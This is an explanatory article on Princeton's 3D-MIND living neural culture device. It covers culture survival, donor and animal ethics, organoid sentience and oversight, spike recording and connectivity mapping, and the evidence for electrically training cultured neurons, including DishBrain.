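Six months is long enough for a culture of rat neurons to mature and for researchers to see whether it can stay active. The drug responses reported in the abstract in Neuroscience News are useful evidence that the tissue was alive, because a drug that acts on neurons wouldn't make a faulty wire produce realistic changes in spiking.

The result doesn't show that all 70,000 neurons survived. The device has only dozens of electrodes, so many cells could die unnoticed. The public accounts also don't describe how firing rates changed over the six months.

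In a declining culture, neurons may fire less often as they weaken or lose connections, and some electrodes may stop detecting spikes even though their wiring is intact. Tanveer and colleagues note that cultures eventually fall silent without additional treatment.

Averages can hide this decline. Suppose 60 electrodes each record five spikes per second, and half of them later go silent. The average across the active electrodes is still five spikes per second, even though the total has fallen from 300 to 150. A convincing record would therefore include both the firing rates and the number of active electrodes for every culture the team started.

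Synchronized bursting is harder to interpret. Neurons in healthy cultures often burst together, partly because they receive no steady input from senses or other brain regions. But as bursts make up more of the activity, the network becomes less useful for computing, because two different inputs may set off the same burst and leave little difference in the readout.

Neural tissue has been kept alive for much longer than six months. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, describes human brain organoids that Paola Arlotta of Harvard University and colleagues kept for five years. The previous record was 694 days, and most laboratories keep organoids for only a few months. Arlotta's team grew 34 organoids and sequenced their RNA every six months to see which genes were active. The organoids continued to mature, and their biological age closely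 followed their time in culture.

That experiment shows that neurons can survive far longer than six months outside a body. Princeton's achievement was keeping electrodes working among living neurons for six months. The upright flexible probes mentioned earlier, which recorded from human neurons in a gel, lasted 45 days, about a quarter as long. But Fu had already recorded from mouse brains for eight months with a similar mesh, so the electronics may not have been the hardest part. A culture lacks a brain's blood supply and defenses against infection, so the laboratory has to supply its nutrients and keep it sterile.

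### Animals and human donors

Using rat neurons means killing rats, and a laboratory that needs fresh neurons for each device has to keep killing them. The public accounts don't include the number of animals the Princeton work required. Human stem cells would avoid this use of animals, since one line can supply cells for years.

Human cultures may still use animal products, however. Many organoids grow in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumors. According to the Nuffield Council, one mouse yields about 6.3 milliliters, enough for 64 to 192 organoids. A thousand organoids would therefore take five to 16 mice. The Council also reports disagreement about how organoids will affect animal use overall. They could replace some drug tests on animals, but interest in transplanting organoids into animals could increase the demand for animals.

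The difficulty with human cells is consent. Donors often agree to a broad range of research, and their cells may be stored for many years. Someone who gave skin cells for medical research may not have imagined them becoming part of a computer. In American studies, some participants felt that an organoid remained connected to the person whose cells it came from.

One remedy is to let donors choose among types of research, or to contact them again when new uses arise. That costs money, and some donors don't want further contact. Remote access adds another difficulty. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents time on living neural cultures over the internet, and the Nuffield Council notes that users don't have to disclose how they plan to use them.

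### Could the tissue have experiences?

The Nuffield Council defines sentience as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain or pleasure. It finds that scientists broadly agree that current organoids lack this capacity. Researchers agree less about what would count as evidence of sentience.

Organoids already form networks, fire spontaneously and respond to stimulation, which raises the concern that they could come to feel. Some respond to light when they include retinal tissue, and at least one group has reported rhythmic activity of a kind also found in working brains. Organoids are also becoming more complex, and since nobody knows which features are sufficient for feeling, researchers might unknowingly create one that can feel.

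We also can't tell from the number of neurons whether 3D-MIND feels anything. Its 70,000 neurons are a tiny fraction of the roughly 86 billion in a human brain, but about half as many as in a fruit fly, and scientists disagree about whether insects have feelings.

Kosik argues that current organoids satisfy almost none of the leading theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, requires a network that broadcasts information widely across the brain. Higher-order theories require some brain areas to represent what other areas are doing. Predictive theories require expectations, learned from the world, that the brain compares with incoming signals. Organoids lack the anatomy for any of these. Integrated information theory is a possible exception, since it starts from a system's cause-and-effect structure instead of brain anatomy, but Kosik considers even that match dubious.

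Kosik also points out that an organoid has no body and has never had one. A fetal brain receives signals from the heart and gut, and later from its own movements. An organoid receives only the pulses that researchers deliver. He writes that producing patterns in response to those pulses is not enough, because by that standard a camera would have vision.

These arguments apply at least as strongly to 3D-MIND, whose cells have lost the anatomy of the hippocampus and, unlike an organoid's, don't tend to rebuild it. But some of the arguments depend on current limits that engineers are trying to remove. Kosik himself thinks the question will become more serious as organoids gain robotic attachments and feedback from their surroundings. The Nuffield Council also lists connection to a computer as a factor that could make sentience more likely.

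Other objections would remain after such improvements to organoids, because they depend on what consciousness is. In an interview with Undark (2025), a co-author of an article on the subject described a view on which consciousness belongs to a whole subject, who uses a brain to exercise it. On that view, an organoid could never be conscious, however complex it became, because it is only a part. Someone who thinks consciousness is a certain kind of neural activity would have no reason to rule out a conscious organoid.

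Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni is more optimistic about testing. One candidate is a test for people in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. A complex response is harder for a computer to compress than a uniform or repetitive one. Kosik suggests that a grid of electrodes could replace the magnetic pulse for organoids. 3D-MIND's electrodes can stimulate and record, so a device like it could be well suited to such a test.

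The result would still be hard to interpret. A study reported by Neuroscience News found that common experiments on consciousness also change how well the brain processes information in general. A measure based on them might therefore detect sophisticated processing even when there is no conscious experience.

### Current guidance

In November 2025, seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to discuss oversight. The main problem they faced, according to the Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), was that university review boards look at one project at a time and no international body follows the field as a whole. The participants favored continuous monitoring and practical guidance, with authority spread across regions. Ethicists at the meeting accepted that rigid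 bans based on speculation could block valuable work.

The Nuffield Council reached a similar position for the United Kingdom. The country's Human Tissue Act doesn't cover tissue made from human cells outside the body, so no regulator is directly responsible for organoids. The Council still considers new legislation premature. It recommends better records and consent procedures, and a framework for identifying tissue that might be sentient. Identifying such tissue could trigger additional ethical review.

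Britain set a precedent for acting before the science is certain when it gave legal protection to octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The decision followed a review that used eight criteria, some based on anatomy and others on behavior. Behavioral criteria would be hard to apply to a culture, which has no muscles to move away from harm.

In October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced an alliance of regulators, funders and tissue banks to write the recommended guidance. Its work will include organoids connected to computers (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, 2026). The same month, Montojo argued in *From Principles to Practice* (2026) that a recent experiment, in which human organoids grew extensively in mice, had made questions about consent and animal welfare more immediate.

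Nearly all of this guidance concerns human tissue, so it would have little bearing on 3D-MIND as long as the device uses rat neurons. Replacing them with human neurons would bring the work closer to medicine and raise the questions about donors that the alliance is now trying to answer.

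## Recording spikes and mapping connections

An electrode detects spikes the same way whichever species the neurons come from. During a spike, charged atoms flow into the neuron in one place and out in another, and current runs through the surrounding fluid to complete the circuit. The fluid resists that current slightly, so the voltage near the cell changes for about a millisecond. The change is usually tens of microvolts, about a thousandth of the voltage change across the neuron's membrane.

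If a current I entered the fluid at a single point, the voltage at a distance r would be

V = I / (4π · σ · r)

where σ is the conductivity of the fluid, or how easily it carries current. Doubling the distance would halve the voltage. A real neuron's signal fades faster than this because, from far away, the inward and outward currents partly cancel. The formula also shows that the signal is weaker in surroundings that conduct well.

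Molina-Martínez, Jentsch and colleagues (2022), in *A multimodal 3D neuro-microphysiological system with neurite-trapping microelectrodes*, simulated a rat neuron in a watery gel whose conductivity they had measured. The simulated spikes exceeded 10 microvolts, roughly the noise level, only within 15 micrometers of the cell body. The neurons in their cultures were 70 to 100 micrometers apart on average, so an ordinary electrode would usually have no cell body within that distance.

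That is only a tenth of the distance that Perna and colleagues give for electrodes in the brain, partly because brain tissue conducts about a fifth as well as the gel. According to Kirhat, 3D-MIND's neurons also grow in a gel, so its electrodes may have a shorter reach than similar ones in a brain. But neurons that attach to the mesh may sit right against an electrode.

### From voltages to spike times

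The raw recording mixes spikes with slow drifts, power-line hum and random noise. A filter keeps only the frequencies that carry most of a spike's signal. *Human iPSC-derived 2D cortical neurons and 3D cortical organoids show fetal brain* used a range of 200 to 3,000 cycles per second, and *Human ALS/FTD brain organoid slice cultures display distinct early astrocyte and targetable* used 600 to 8,000.

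A program then marks a spike wherever the voltage crosses a threshold, which researchers set as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. The ALS/FTD team used three standard deviations, and the team studying cortical organoids used six. If the noise followed a bell curve and the equipment took 25,000 independent samples per second, noise alone would cross a threshold of three standard deviations about 34 times per second, four about 0.8 times per second, and six about once every 11 hours. Successive samples of real noise resemble one another, so the true counts are lower, but firing rates from laboratories with different thresholds are still hard to compare. A high threshold also misses the fainter spikes of more distant neurons.

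One electrode often picks up several neurons. Ardelean and Portase (2025), in *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting*, compare separating them to following one voice at a noisy party. The method, called spike sorting, relies on each neuron's spikes having a fairly constant shape at a given electrode. The program in *Sorting Overlapping Spike Waveforms from Electrode and Tetrode Recordings* cuts out a millisecond of signal around each low point. Sorting programs generally summarize each snippet with a few numbers, such as its height and width, and group similar snippets. Each group represents one probable neuron.

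Errors in these groups can affect a map of connections. If two neurons near the same electrode fire at once, their combined waveform may match neither, and the program may discard both spikes. Neurons that often fire together would then appear to do so rarely. *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings* presents a method for correcting such errors.

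Sorting spikes gets harder over six months because a neuron's spikes change shape if the cell moves relative to the electrode. A program may then count the cell as a new neuron. It isn't clear from the public accounts of 3D-MIND whether the team sorted its spikes. Princeton University refers to connections "between key neurons", but the maps could instead link electrode sites, each of which picks up several cells.

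The last step is to divide the recording into short intervals, or bins, and count the spikes in each. Bins of 1 millisecond preserve the order in which nearby neurons fired, while bins of 100 milliseconds lose that order but show bursts clearly.

### From spike times to a map

A functional connectivity map shows which sites tend to be active together or in sequence. *Emergent Functional Properties of Neuronal Networks with Controlled Topology* describes a typical method. For each pair of sites, a program counts how often a spike at one follows a spike at the other by each possible delay. It then divides the highest count by √(N_A · N_B), where N_A and N_B are the numbers of spikes at the two sites. Without this division, busy sites would look connected simply because they have more spikes to match.

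This invented example has eight spikes at each site during one second. A match is a spike at B that comes 3 to 7 milliseconds after a spike at A.

| Site | Spike times (milliseconds) | Matches | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 130, 210, 350, 420, 560, 790, 880 | | |
| B, as recorded | 45, 134, 215, 300, 424, 565, 700, 794 | 6 | 0.75 |
| B, shuffled once | 12, 171, 243, 354, 398, 611, 668, 838 | 1 | 0.125 |

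Six of the eight spikes at B come 4 or 5 milliseconds after a spike at A, so the strength is 6/√(8 · 8), or 0.75. To estimate how many matches would occur by chance, the program moves each spike at B by a random amount, here up to 60 milliseconds in either direction. This keeps the number of spikes and their rough timing but removes any precise relationship with A. One shuffle left a single match, between the spikes at 350 and 354 milliseconds.

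A program would repeat the shuffle thousands of times. With these spike times, the average would be about 0.3 matches, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Under the recipe, a link counts if its number of matches exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations. Here that means two or more matches, so six is far above the threshold.

But two matches would also be enough, and at least two would occur by chance in about 3% of shuffles. Fifty electrodes form 1,225 pairs. If every pair behaved like this one but had no real relationship, nearly 40 false links would appear at this delay alone. One second of data is therefore far too little, and real recordings last minutes or hours.

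The method also discards links that would require a signal to travel faster than 400 millimeters per second. For example, it would discard a 5-millisecond link between sites 3 millimeters apart, because a signal at that speed covers only 2 millimeters in that time.

Many laboratories use a different measure, the spike time tiling coefficient. It takes the share of each site's spikes that fall within a set time of a spike at the other site, then corrects for the share expected by chance. Unlike a delayed correlation, it does not indicate which site fired first. The time window also matters. *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* (Hernandez, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) used 10 milliseconds, whereas the ALS/FTD team used 175, long enough for activity to pass through many neurons in a row.

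### Why a correlation doesn't prove a synapse

Suppose an unrecorded neuron, C, sends signals that reach A after 2 milliseconds and B after 7. B will then tend to fire 5 milliseconds after A, even if no synapse connects them. A could also influence B indirectly, by exciting an unrecorded neuron that excites B. Shuffling can't detect either problem, because it only tests whether the correlation could be due to chance.

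Short delays help somewhat. *Scalable inference of functional neural connectivity at submillisecond timescales* (2025) looked for excitatory connections in recordings from the hippocampus, using correlation peaks at delays of 0.3 to 2.5 milliseconds. It found connections in about 4% of neuron pairs in the CA3 region. This agreed with anatomical estimates, which is good evidence that correlations can recover the broad pattern of wiring. However, that check relied on known anatomy, and nobody has traced the new connections that cells form in a culture like 3D-MIND.

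Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) also provided some theoretical support in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, showing that the fastest components of the correlations reveal direct connections in a wide range of model networks. Their equations apply to steady-state networks whose neurons fire out of step with one another. Cultured neurons often burst together, so the method may not work well for them without changes.

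A functional map can also change when the wiring doesn't. Hernandez and colleagues gave organoids gabazine, a drug that blocks the receptors through which inhibitory neurons quiet their neighbors. After 30 minutes, correlations between neurons had increased significantly, although firing rates had not changed. The test covered only three organoids and 133 probable neurons. Still, half an hour is very little time for a network to rewire itself, so the most likely explanation is that inhibition no longer limited the effect of existing connections.

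The Princeton team followed "evolving connectivity maps" for six months, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News. The maps could have changed because synapses formed, disappeared, strengthened or weakened, but also because inhibition matured, some neurons died or some electrodes stopped working. The public accounts don't give the measure of correlation, the number of links or the cut-off for accepting a link.

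A denser map does not necessarily indicate a better network, because a culture whose sites all become strongly correlated may simply be bursting more. In mouse organoids with few inhibitory neurons, Hernandez and colleagues found that correlations kept rising over about six weeks of recordings, whereas in a living cortex early synchrony gives way to more independent activity.

### Stimulating one site and recording at another

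A more convincing test is to send a pulse to site A and see whether B responds. The researchers choose when the pulse arrives, so a hidden neuron can't have caused both the pulse and the response. If B fires after many pulses delivered at random times, and rarely otherwise, activity at A must influence B somehow.

The route from A to B may still be indirect. *Micro Three-Dimensional Neuronal Cultures Generate Developing Cortex-Like Activity Patterns* (Ming, Hasan and colleagues, 2020) describes 3D cultures of only a few tens of neurons, in which stimulating a single neuron could reliably set off a burst across the culture. Molina-Martínez and colleagues made neurons sensitive to light and triggered bursts throughout the well by pulsing blue light on a square 200 micrometers wide. In such a network, B would respond to almost any effective stimulus, whether or not A had a synapse onto it.

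Timing can narrow down the possibilities. A response that arrives 3 milliseconds after nearly every pulse is more likely to be direct than one that arrives anywhere between 20 and 60 milliseconds later. But an electrical pulse may also excite fibers from elsewhere that pass by the electrode. The pulse also produces a large disturbance in the recording. *A human corticospinal organoid-slice connectoid model informs enhancer strategies for post-injury axon* used software to remove this disturbance before looking for spikes, but it is worst just after the pulse, when the most direct responses arrive.

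The array in *3D high-density microelectrode array with optical stimulation and drug delivery for investigating* can deliver light and drugs locally inside a 3D culture. Its developers used it to study connections between two groups of neurons and measure the delays at their synapses. If light on one group makes the other fire, and a drug that blocks synapses stops the response, the signal probably crossed a synapse.

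Recording from inside the cells gives still better evidence, because it can detect the small voltage change that a synapse causes even when the receiving neuron doesn't fire. Harvard Gazette's *Neurons on device* (2019) describes a chip that recorded from inside more than 1,700 rat neurons. Twenty minutes of data revealed more than 300 synaptic connections, or roughly one for every 10,000 of the about 2.9 million one-way connections possible among 1,700 neurons. Many of the rest presumably don't exist, but the method may also have missed some.

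The Princeton team could have tested the connections in its maps by stimulating neurons through 3D-MIND's electrodes, but the public accounts don't say whether it did.

### Fifty electrodes for 70,000 neurons

Princeton University mentions "dozens" of electrodes. If there were 50, for example, there would be 1,400 neurons per electrode, far more than a single electrode could tell apart.

The number of neurons an electrode can reach depends heavily on its range. At the standard density in Molina-Martínez and colleagues' cultures, 3,000 cells per cubic millimeter, a sphere with a radius of 15 micrometers contains an average of 0.04 cells, and one with a radius of 150 micrometers contains about 42. The public accounts don't give the density of the Princeton culture.

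Suppose a program could distinguish five neurons at each of the 50 electrodes. The team would then follow 250 neurons, or 0.36% of the total. The share of connections would be much smaller, because both neurons in a pair must be among the 250, and only about one pair in 79,000 would qualify. If each neuron received input from a hypothetical 1,000 others, the team would record fewer than four of those inputs on average.

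Nearly every correlation in such a map could therefore have a hidden cause. A small group of neurons could drive much of the network without any of them appearing on the map. A pathway between two layers could also form with little effect on the recordings. Large bursts are much easier to detect because they reach most electrodes. As a result, a map from sparse electrodes may make the network look simpler and more synchronized than it is.

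Charitat, Geffray and Pouzat (2026), in *Simulation Based Inference of a Simple Neural Network Structure*, estimate the probability that neurons connect rather than reconstruct the wiring among recorded neurons, which they consider the wrong goal when so many others are unrecorded. They simulate whole networks with different connection probabilities, then look for the probability that best reproduces simple features of the recorded activity, such as firing rates. In a test with 10 recorded neurons out of a simulated 1,000, this gave a significantly better estimate than reconstructing the small recorded network. The model was deliberately simple, with identical neurons and only excitatory synapses. The method also doesn't show whether one particular neuron connects to another, which an engineer would need to know to change that connection.

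Incomplete sampling may do much less harm to computing than to claims about how the network is organized. A program that recognizes patterns could work without anyone understanding the wiring, as long as the recorded activity differs reliably from one input to another.

### Testing the network with drugs

Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, can show whether a recorded signal is biological. It blocks the channels that let sodium into a neuron during a spike, so a "spike" that persists after a sufficient dose probably comes from the electronics. The team studying human cortical organoids recorded the same organoids before treatment, with tetrodotoxin present and after washing it out. Activity that returns after washing also shows that the drug silenced the neurons without killing them. Silencing a network can also serve as a control in tests of computing.

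Physics World's *In vitro platform enables realistic studies of neurological disorders* describes the neuro-microphysiological system (neuro-MPS), which Molina-Martínez and colleagues built for drug testing. It holds up to 18 separate cultures, each in a gel about a millimeter thick, with all the electrodes in the floor. A thin cap with tunnels 5 micrometers wide covers each electrode. Neurons grow fibers into the tunnels, which confine the current and raise the signal from about 5 microvolts to as much as several hundred. Uncapped electrodes detected about one spike every 100 seconds, while the capped designs averaged between one and three per second.

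The researchers tested the platform on mouse hippocampal neurons with two drugs. Picrotoxin, which blocks inhibition, raised the firing rate even at a low concentration of 0.1 micromolar. Bursts became less frequent, but the neurons fired faster during them. Tetrodotoxin reduced the firing rate and the number, length and intensity of bursts, but only at higher concentrations. The two drugs changed the firing rate in opposite directions, as their known actions predict, so the signals almost certainly came from working neurons.

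Molina-Martínez and colleagues also argue that recordings from electrodes in the floor can represent activity throughout the gel. They filmed neurons at least 500 micrometers above the electrodes, using a protein that brightens as calcium enters an active cell. The cells lit up when the electrodes recorded bursts. This is good evidence that the whole culture bursts together, but weaker evidence that the electrodes capture scattered spikes from every height. A fiber in a tunnel could also belong to a cell almost anywhere nearby. Electrodes at known heights, as in 3D-MIND, should be more useful for mapping activity by depth.

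The platform's most promising medical result involved rotenone, a pesticide that produces changes resembling Parkinson's disease. A dose of 0.05 micromolar reduced the neurons' activity within 10 minutes. Visible changes in the cells took 24 hours to appear at 10 times that dose, and 6 hours at 100 times. Electrical recording could therefore reveal harm that a microscope would miss or show only much later.

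Northwestern University also reports drug responses from its organoid framework. The drug 4-aminopyridine, which helps some people with multiple sclerosis walk, increased signaling, while botulinum toxin, which blocks communication between nerve cells, disrupted coordinated activity. The public accounts of 3D-MIND don't name the drugs the Princeton team tested or give the size of the effects.

Comparing patients is harder than comparing a culture before and after a drug. *Patient-derived brain organoids reveal divergent neuronal activity across subpopulations of autism spectrum* compared firing rates, bursts and connectivity in organoids grown from different people's cells. A difference between two organoids might reflect the donors' biology, but also how the organoids grew or how close their cells lay to the electrodes. Even with mouse neurons, Molina-Martínez and colleagues found that most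 of the variation in spontaneous activity came from differences between batches of cells. Comparing patients therefore requires many cultures from each donor, which is fairly practical on a plate with 18 wells but much slower if each culture needs its own 3D mesh.

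## Changing connections with electrical stimulation

Neurons change their own connections as they fire. When a synapse becomes stronger and stays that way for an hour or more, neuroscientists call the change long-term potentiation. They call a lasting weakening long-term depression. Engineers can't set a synapse's strength directly, but they can make neurons fire in patterns that tend to produce one change or the other.

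### How the order of two spikes matters

The neuron that sends a signal across a synapse is the presynaptic neuron, and the one that receives it is the postsynaptic neuron. If the presynaptic neuron fires just before the postsynaptic one, it may have helped to cause the second spike, and the synapse tends to strengthen. If it fires just afterward, it can't have helped, and the synapse tends to weaken. This effect is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The standard rule for it is

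Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative

where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength after one pair of spikes, and Δt is the time of the postsynaptic spike minus the time of the presynaptic spike. A₊ and A₋ are the largest changes possible in each direction. The time constants τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move further apart.

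For illustration, let A₊ and A₋ both be 0.3% and both time constants be 20 milliseconds. If the presynaptic neuron fires at 100 milliseconds and the postsynaptic neuron at 110, Δt is +10 and the synapse strengthens by about 0.18%. If the two neurons swap times, Δt is −10 and the synapse weakens by the same amount. A hundred repetitions would strengthen or weaken the synapse by about 18%, assuming that each adds equally. With 50 milliseconds between the spikes, the total change would be only 2.5%.

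The rule treats each pair of spikes separately, but cultured neurons often fire in bursts that contain many pairs in both orders. A culture's own bursts may therefore undo a change that researchers have made. An electrode also excites whatever neurons and fibers are nearby, so it can't target a single synapse.

### What Princeton reports

According to the abstract in Neuroscience News, the team used long-term stimulation to "train neural networks by tuning the connectivity strengths between neurons". Princeton University uses the word "trained" only for the algorithm.

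| Account | What the training refers to |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the journal paper | The living network |
| Princeton's announcement | The algorithm |
| Summary added by Neuroscience News | The living network, "trained to recognize complex electrical patterns" |
| Key facts added by Neuroscience News | The algorithm |
| Questions and answers added by Neuroscience News | The living network; the algorithm only "reads" it |

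The summary that Neuroscience News added goes further than the abstract and the announcement, neither of which says that stimulation taught the neurons to recognize anything.

An algorithm can tell patterns apart even if no synapse changes. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, for example, presents its work as a study of encoding and decoding, not as a direct test of learning. So 3D-MIND's success at telling patterns apart isn't evidence that the tuning worked. A higher score after the tuning than before it, with a newly trained algorithm each time, would be better evidence. The public accounts don't report such a comparison, describe the pulses the team used for tuning, or say how much the connections changed.

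### Paired pulses, rapid trains and feedback

Researchers have tried three main ways of changing connections in a culture. One is to send a pulse to one electrode and another to a second electrode a few milliseconds later, then repeat the pair many times. This method relies directly on spike timing, and reversing the order should reverse the effect. It works only if the neurons at the two sites are already connected, so researchers need some kind of connectivity map first.

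Another way to change connections is to send a rapid train of pulses, called a tetanus, through one or more electrodes. Researchers can do this without knowing how the neurons are connected, but they have less control over which connections change.

With feedback, each stimulus depends on how the network responded to the last one. The researchers choose the response they want but don't specify which connections should produce it. If the method works, it may be hard to tell which synapses were responsible.

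Princeton's description of strengthening and weakening connections "between key neurons" fits paired pulses best, but the public accounts don't name the method.

### Plasticity or drift?

In *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays* (2006), Wagenaar, Pine and Potter list six earlier reports of plasticity in flat cultures. As far as they knew, no other laboratory had confirmed any of the six in a peer-reviewed paper.

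In one of the six, a 1999 experiment, Jimbo and colleagues sent 10 pulses to one electrode at a rate of 20 per second, and repeated this 20 times at five-second intervals. The treatment took less than two minutes. Before and after it, they tested the network by sending single pulses to each of 64 electrodes. Across the whole array, the responses to some test electrodes increased after the treatment, while the responses to others decreased. Whether they increased or decreased depended on how closely the responses to that test electrode had matched the responses to the treated electrode beforehand.

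Wagenaar and his colleagues tried several related methods in 112 experiments on 18 cultures of rat neurons. They recorded for two hours, stimulated the culture, then recorded again. They counted a change after stimulation only if it was larger than the culture's drift between the first and second hours.

Of 28 experiments that used strong stimulation to try to change the pattern of bursts, one gave a significant result. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one or two by chance.

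In other experiments, Wagenaar and colleagues saw changes that closely resembled those reported by Jimbo and colleagues, with responses to one electrode rising or falling across the whole array. But equally large changes appeared when they hadn't stimulated the culture between tests. They traced these changes to bursts. Most test pulses produced 10 to 100 spikes across the array, while a pulse that happened to set off a burst could produce more than 500.

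Suppose an ordinary response has 50 spikes and a burst has 500. If four of the 20 test pulses in an hour set off bursts, the average response is 140 spikes. If five do in the next hour, the average is about 163. One extra burst has raised the average by 16%, and the increase shows up at most electrodes because a burst reaches most of them.

This probably doesn't explain all of the 1999 result. Chance bursts wouldn't make the direction of a change depend on how similar the earlier responses had been, and Wagenaar and colleagues found no such dependence in their data. But the 1999 report didn't divide the recording before stimulation into two periods, so nobody can tell how much of the change was drift.

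The 2006 experiments did produce one clear success. The researchers sent pulses to two electrodes 5 milliseconds apart, in fluid with extra magnesium to reduce bursting. Afterward, responses to the first electrode had increased and responses to the second had decreased. A learning rule based on spike timing would produce these changes if both electrodes excited the same target neurons. Signals from the first electrode would often reach a target just before the second electrode made it fire, while signals from the second would often arrive just after the first had made it fire. The result came from 167 combinations of electrodes, but these were from only eight experiments on four cultures, so they were far from independent.

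The original paper attributed this success to a different treatment, in which constant background pulses suppressed the bursts. *Correction* (Wagenaar, Pine and Potter, 2007) reports that the researchers had accidentally swapped two sets of data. The background pulses had produced no significant effect, even with 150 trains of paired pulses instead of 20. The corrected result is more surprising because magnesium partly blocks the NMDA receptors that many synapses need for long-term potentiation.

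The failures were probably not caused by unhealthy cultures, because the cultures responded normally to drugs and test pulses, and their spontaneous activity resembled that in earlier studies. Wagenaar and colleagues suggest that frequent bursts may have reversed the changes, or that thousands of earlier bursts had already made the synapses as strong as they could get. Cultures also lack some of the chemical signals that influence plasticity in a brain.

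Other groups continued to report positive results. *Time-Dependent Increase in Network Response to Stimulation* found that rapid trains made networks respond more strongly than untrained controls 20 to 50 milliseconds after each test pulse. Activity that late has to pass through synapses, so the electrodes exciting nearby cells more easily can't fully explain the increase. But in 2015 the review *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* still described learning in cultures as controversial.

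### Rewarding a network by leaving it alone

In 2001 Shahaf and Marom reported that they could train a flat culture by removing a stimulus. They sent a pulse through a pair of electrodes every one to three seconds and watched for extra spikes at a chosen site 50 to 60 milliseconds later. They stopped the pulses when the desired response appeared, or after 10 minutes at most. As they repeated the procedure, the culture needed fewer pulses to produce the response. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* points out that the method was general, because the experimenters could choose the input site, the output site and the response they wanted in a network with random wiring.

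In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) repeated the experiment because others had found it hard to reproduce. They chose an output site that initially responded to about a tenth of the pulses, and stopped stimulating once it had responded to at least two of the last 10. After a five-minute rest, they started again.

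Six of their 16 attempts ended early because they couldn't find a suitable output site or because the network soon stopped responding well. In five of the other 10, the number of pulses needed fell at first, rose around the twentieth cycle, and then settled at a low level. In three it was low from the start, and in two it fluctuated with no clear trend. Averaged over all 10, the decline was significant.

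The three cultures that did well immediately aren't good evidence of learning, because early success could easily be luck. A site that responds at random to a tenth of pulses has a 26% chance of responding to at least two of the first 10. Only a decline over many cycles suggests that the network has changed.

Le Feber and his colleagues also measured the effect on connections throughout the network. They multiplied the share of connections that changed significantly by the average size of the change to get a "plasticity index". An index of 1 would mean that every connection had changed by 100%.

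| Treatment, about five hours | Experiments | Connections that changed | Average size of change | Plasticity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback | 10 | 65% | 55% | 0.43 |
| Pulses at random electrodes | 4 | 35% | 57% | 0.20 |
| No stimulation | 7 | 34% | 28% | 0.10 |

Training with feedback changed the networks significantly more than random pulses or no stimulation did. The trained cultures averaged 26 days old, compared with 41 and 34 for the other two groups, so age may explain some of the difference. Training also changed many connections in the experiments where the desired response never became easier to produce, so le Feber and colleagues had good evidence of plasticity in every culture but of learning in only some.

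The bottom row is especially relevant to 3D-MIND because it shows that a third of the connections changed significantly in five hours with no stimulation. Over six months, a culture could change a lot even without stimulation.

### Changing a chosen connection

The best evidence that researchers can change particular connections comes from a much denser array. In *Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation* (2026), Kumar, Bossard and colleagues at ETH Zurich used a chip with 26,400 electrodes spaced 17.5 micrometers apart. They first looked for pairs of sites that already seemed to be connected. They then sent one pulse to the presynaptic site and a short train of pulses to the postsynaptic site, up to 10 milliseconds earlier or later.

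To look for an effect, they measured how soon and how often the second site fired after a spike at the first. They compared each stimulated pair with unstimulated pairs in the same network over the same period, to rule out drift that affected the whole culture. In flat cultures, 87 of 227 pairs (38%) changed significantly. In control tests, which included sending pulses to only one of the two sites, one of 36 pairs changed significantly.

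The team also checked the effect more directly by recording from inside a neuron with a fine glass pipette. After 100 paired stimulations, signals from another neuron produced voltage changes that were 20% larger on average. Three more cells gave similar results.

The real success rate may be higher than 38%, because some pulses failed to make the neurons fire, and in computer simulations the detection method reliably found only changes in strength of more than about 20% to 30%. However, many connections changed in the wrong direction, particularly when Kumar and colleagues tried to strengthen them. Stimulation can alter a chosen connection fairly often, but it can't yet set one to a chosen strength.

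The stimulation also worked in brain organoids and slices of mouse brain, where 20 of 52 pairs changed. This makes Princeton's claim more plausible, since 3D tissue can evidently respond to such stimulation. But the Zurich team could choose from thousands of sites, and its pulses directly excited only neurons within about 35 micrometers of the chosen site. With only dozens of electrodes, the Princeton team would have had to work with whichever cells were close enough, so it probably changed connections between small groups of neurons rather than between individually selected cells.

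### DishBrain and Pong

The best-known experiment with feedback is DishBrain, which Cortical Labs and its collaborators published in the journal *Neuron* on 12 October 2022. The researchers used flat cultures of mouse or human neurons, according to Robitzski's *How Neurons in a Dish Learned to Play “Pong”*. Pong is a 1972 video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

The NESS's *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), a blog post critical of the publicity, explains how the system worked. Pulses on the left or right of the array represented the ball's position, and their rate increased as the ball came closer. A program turned the network's response into paddle movements. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and random stimulation after a miss.

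The researchers suggested that predictable stimulation lets connections stabilize, while random stimulation disrupts them. The neurons would then tend to repeat activity that leads to a hit and change activity that leads to a miss. The cultures eventually performed better than chance, though not very well, and the human neurons learned faster than the mouse neurons.

The main result is that the cultures' responses improved when those responses determined what stimulation came next. The post objects to describing the cultures as playing Pong, because the same signals could have controlled hundreds of other displays. That is true, and the neurons could not have known there was a game, but the objection doesn't affect the main result.

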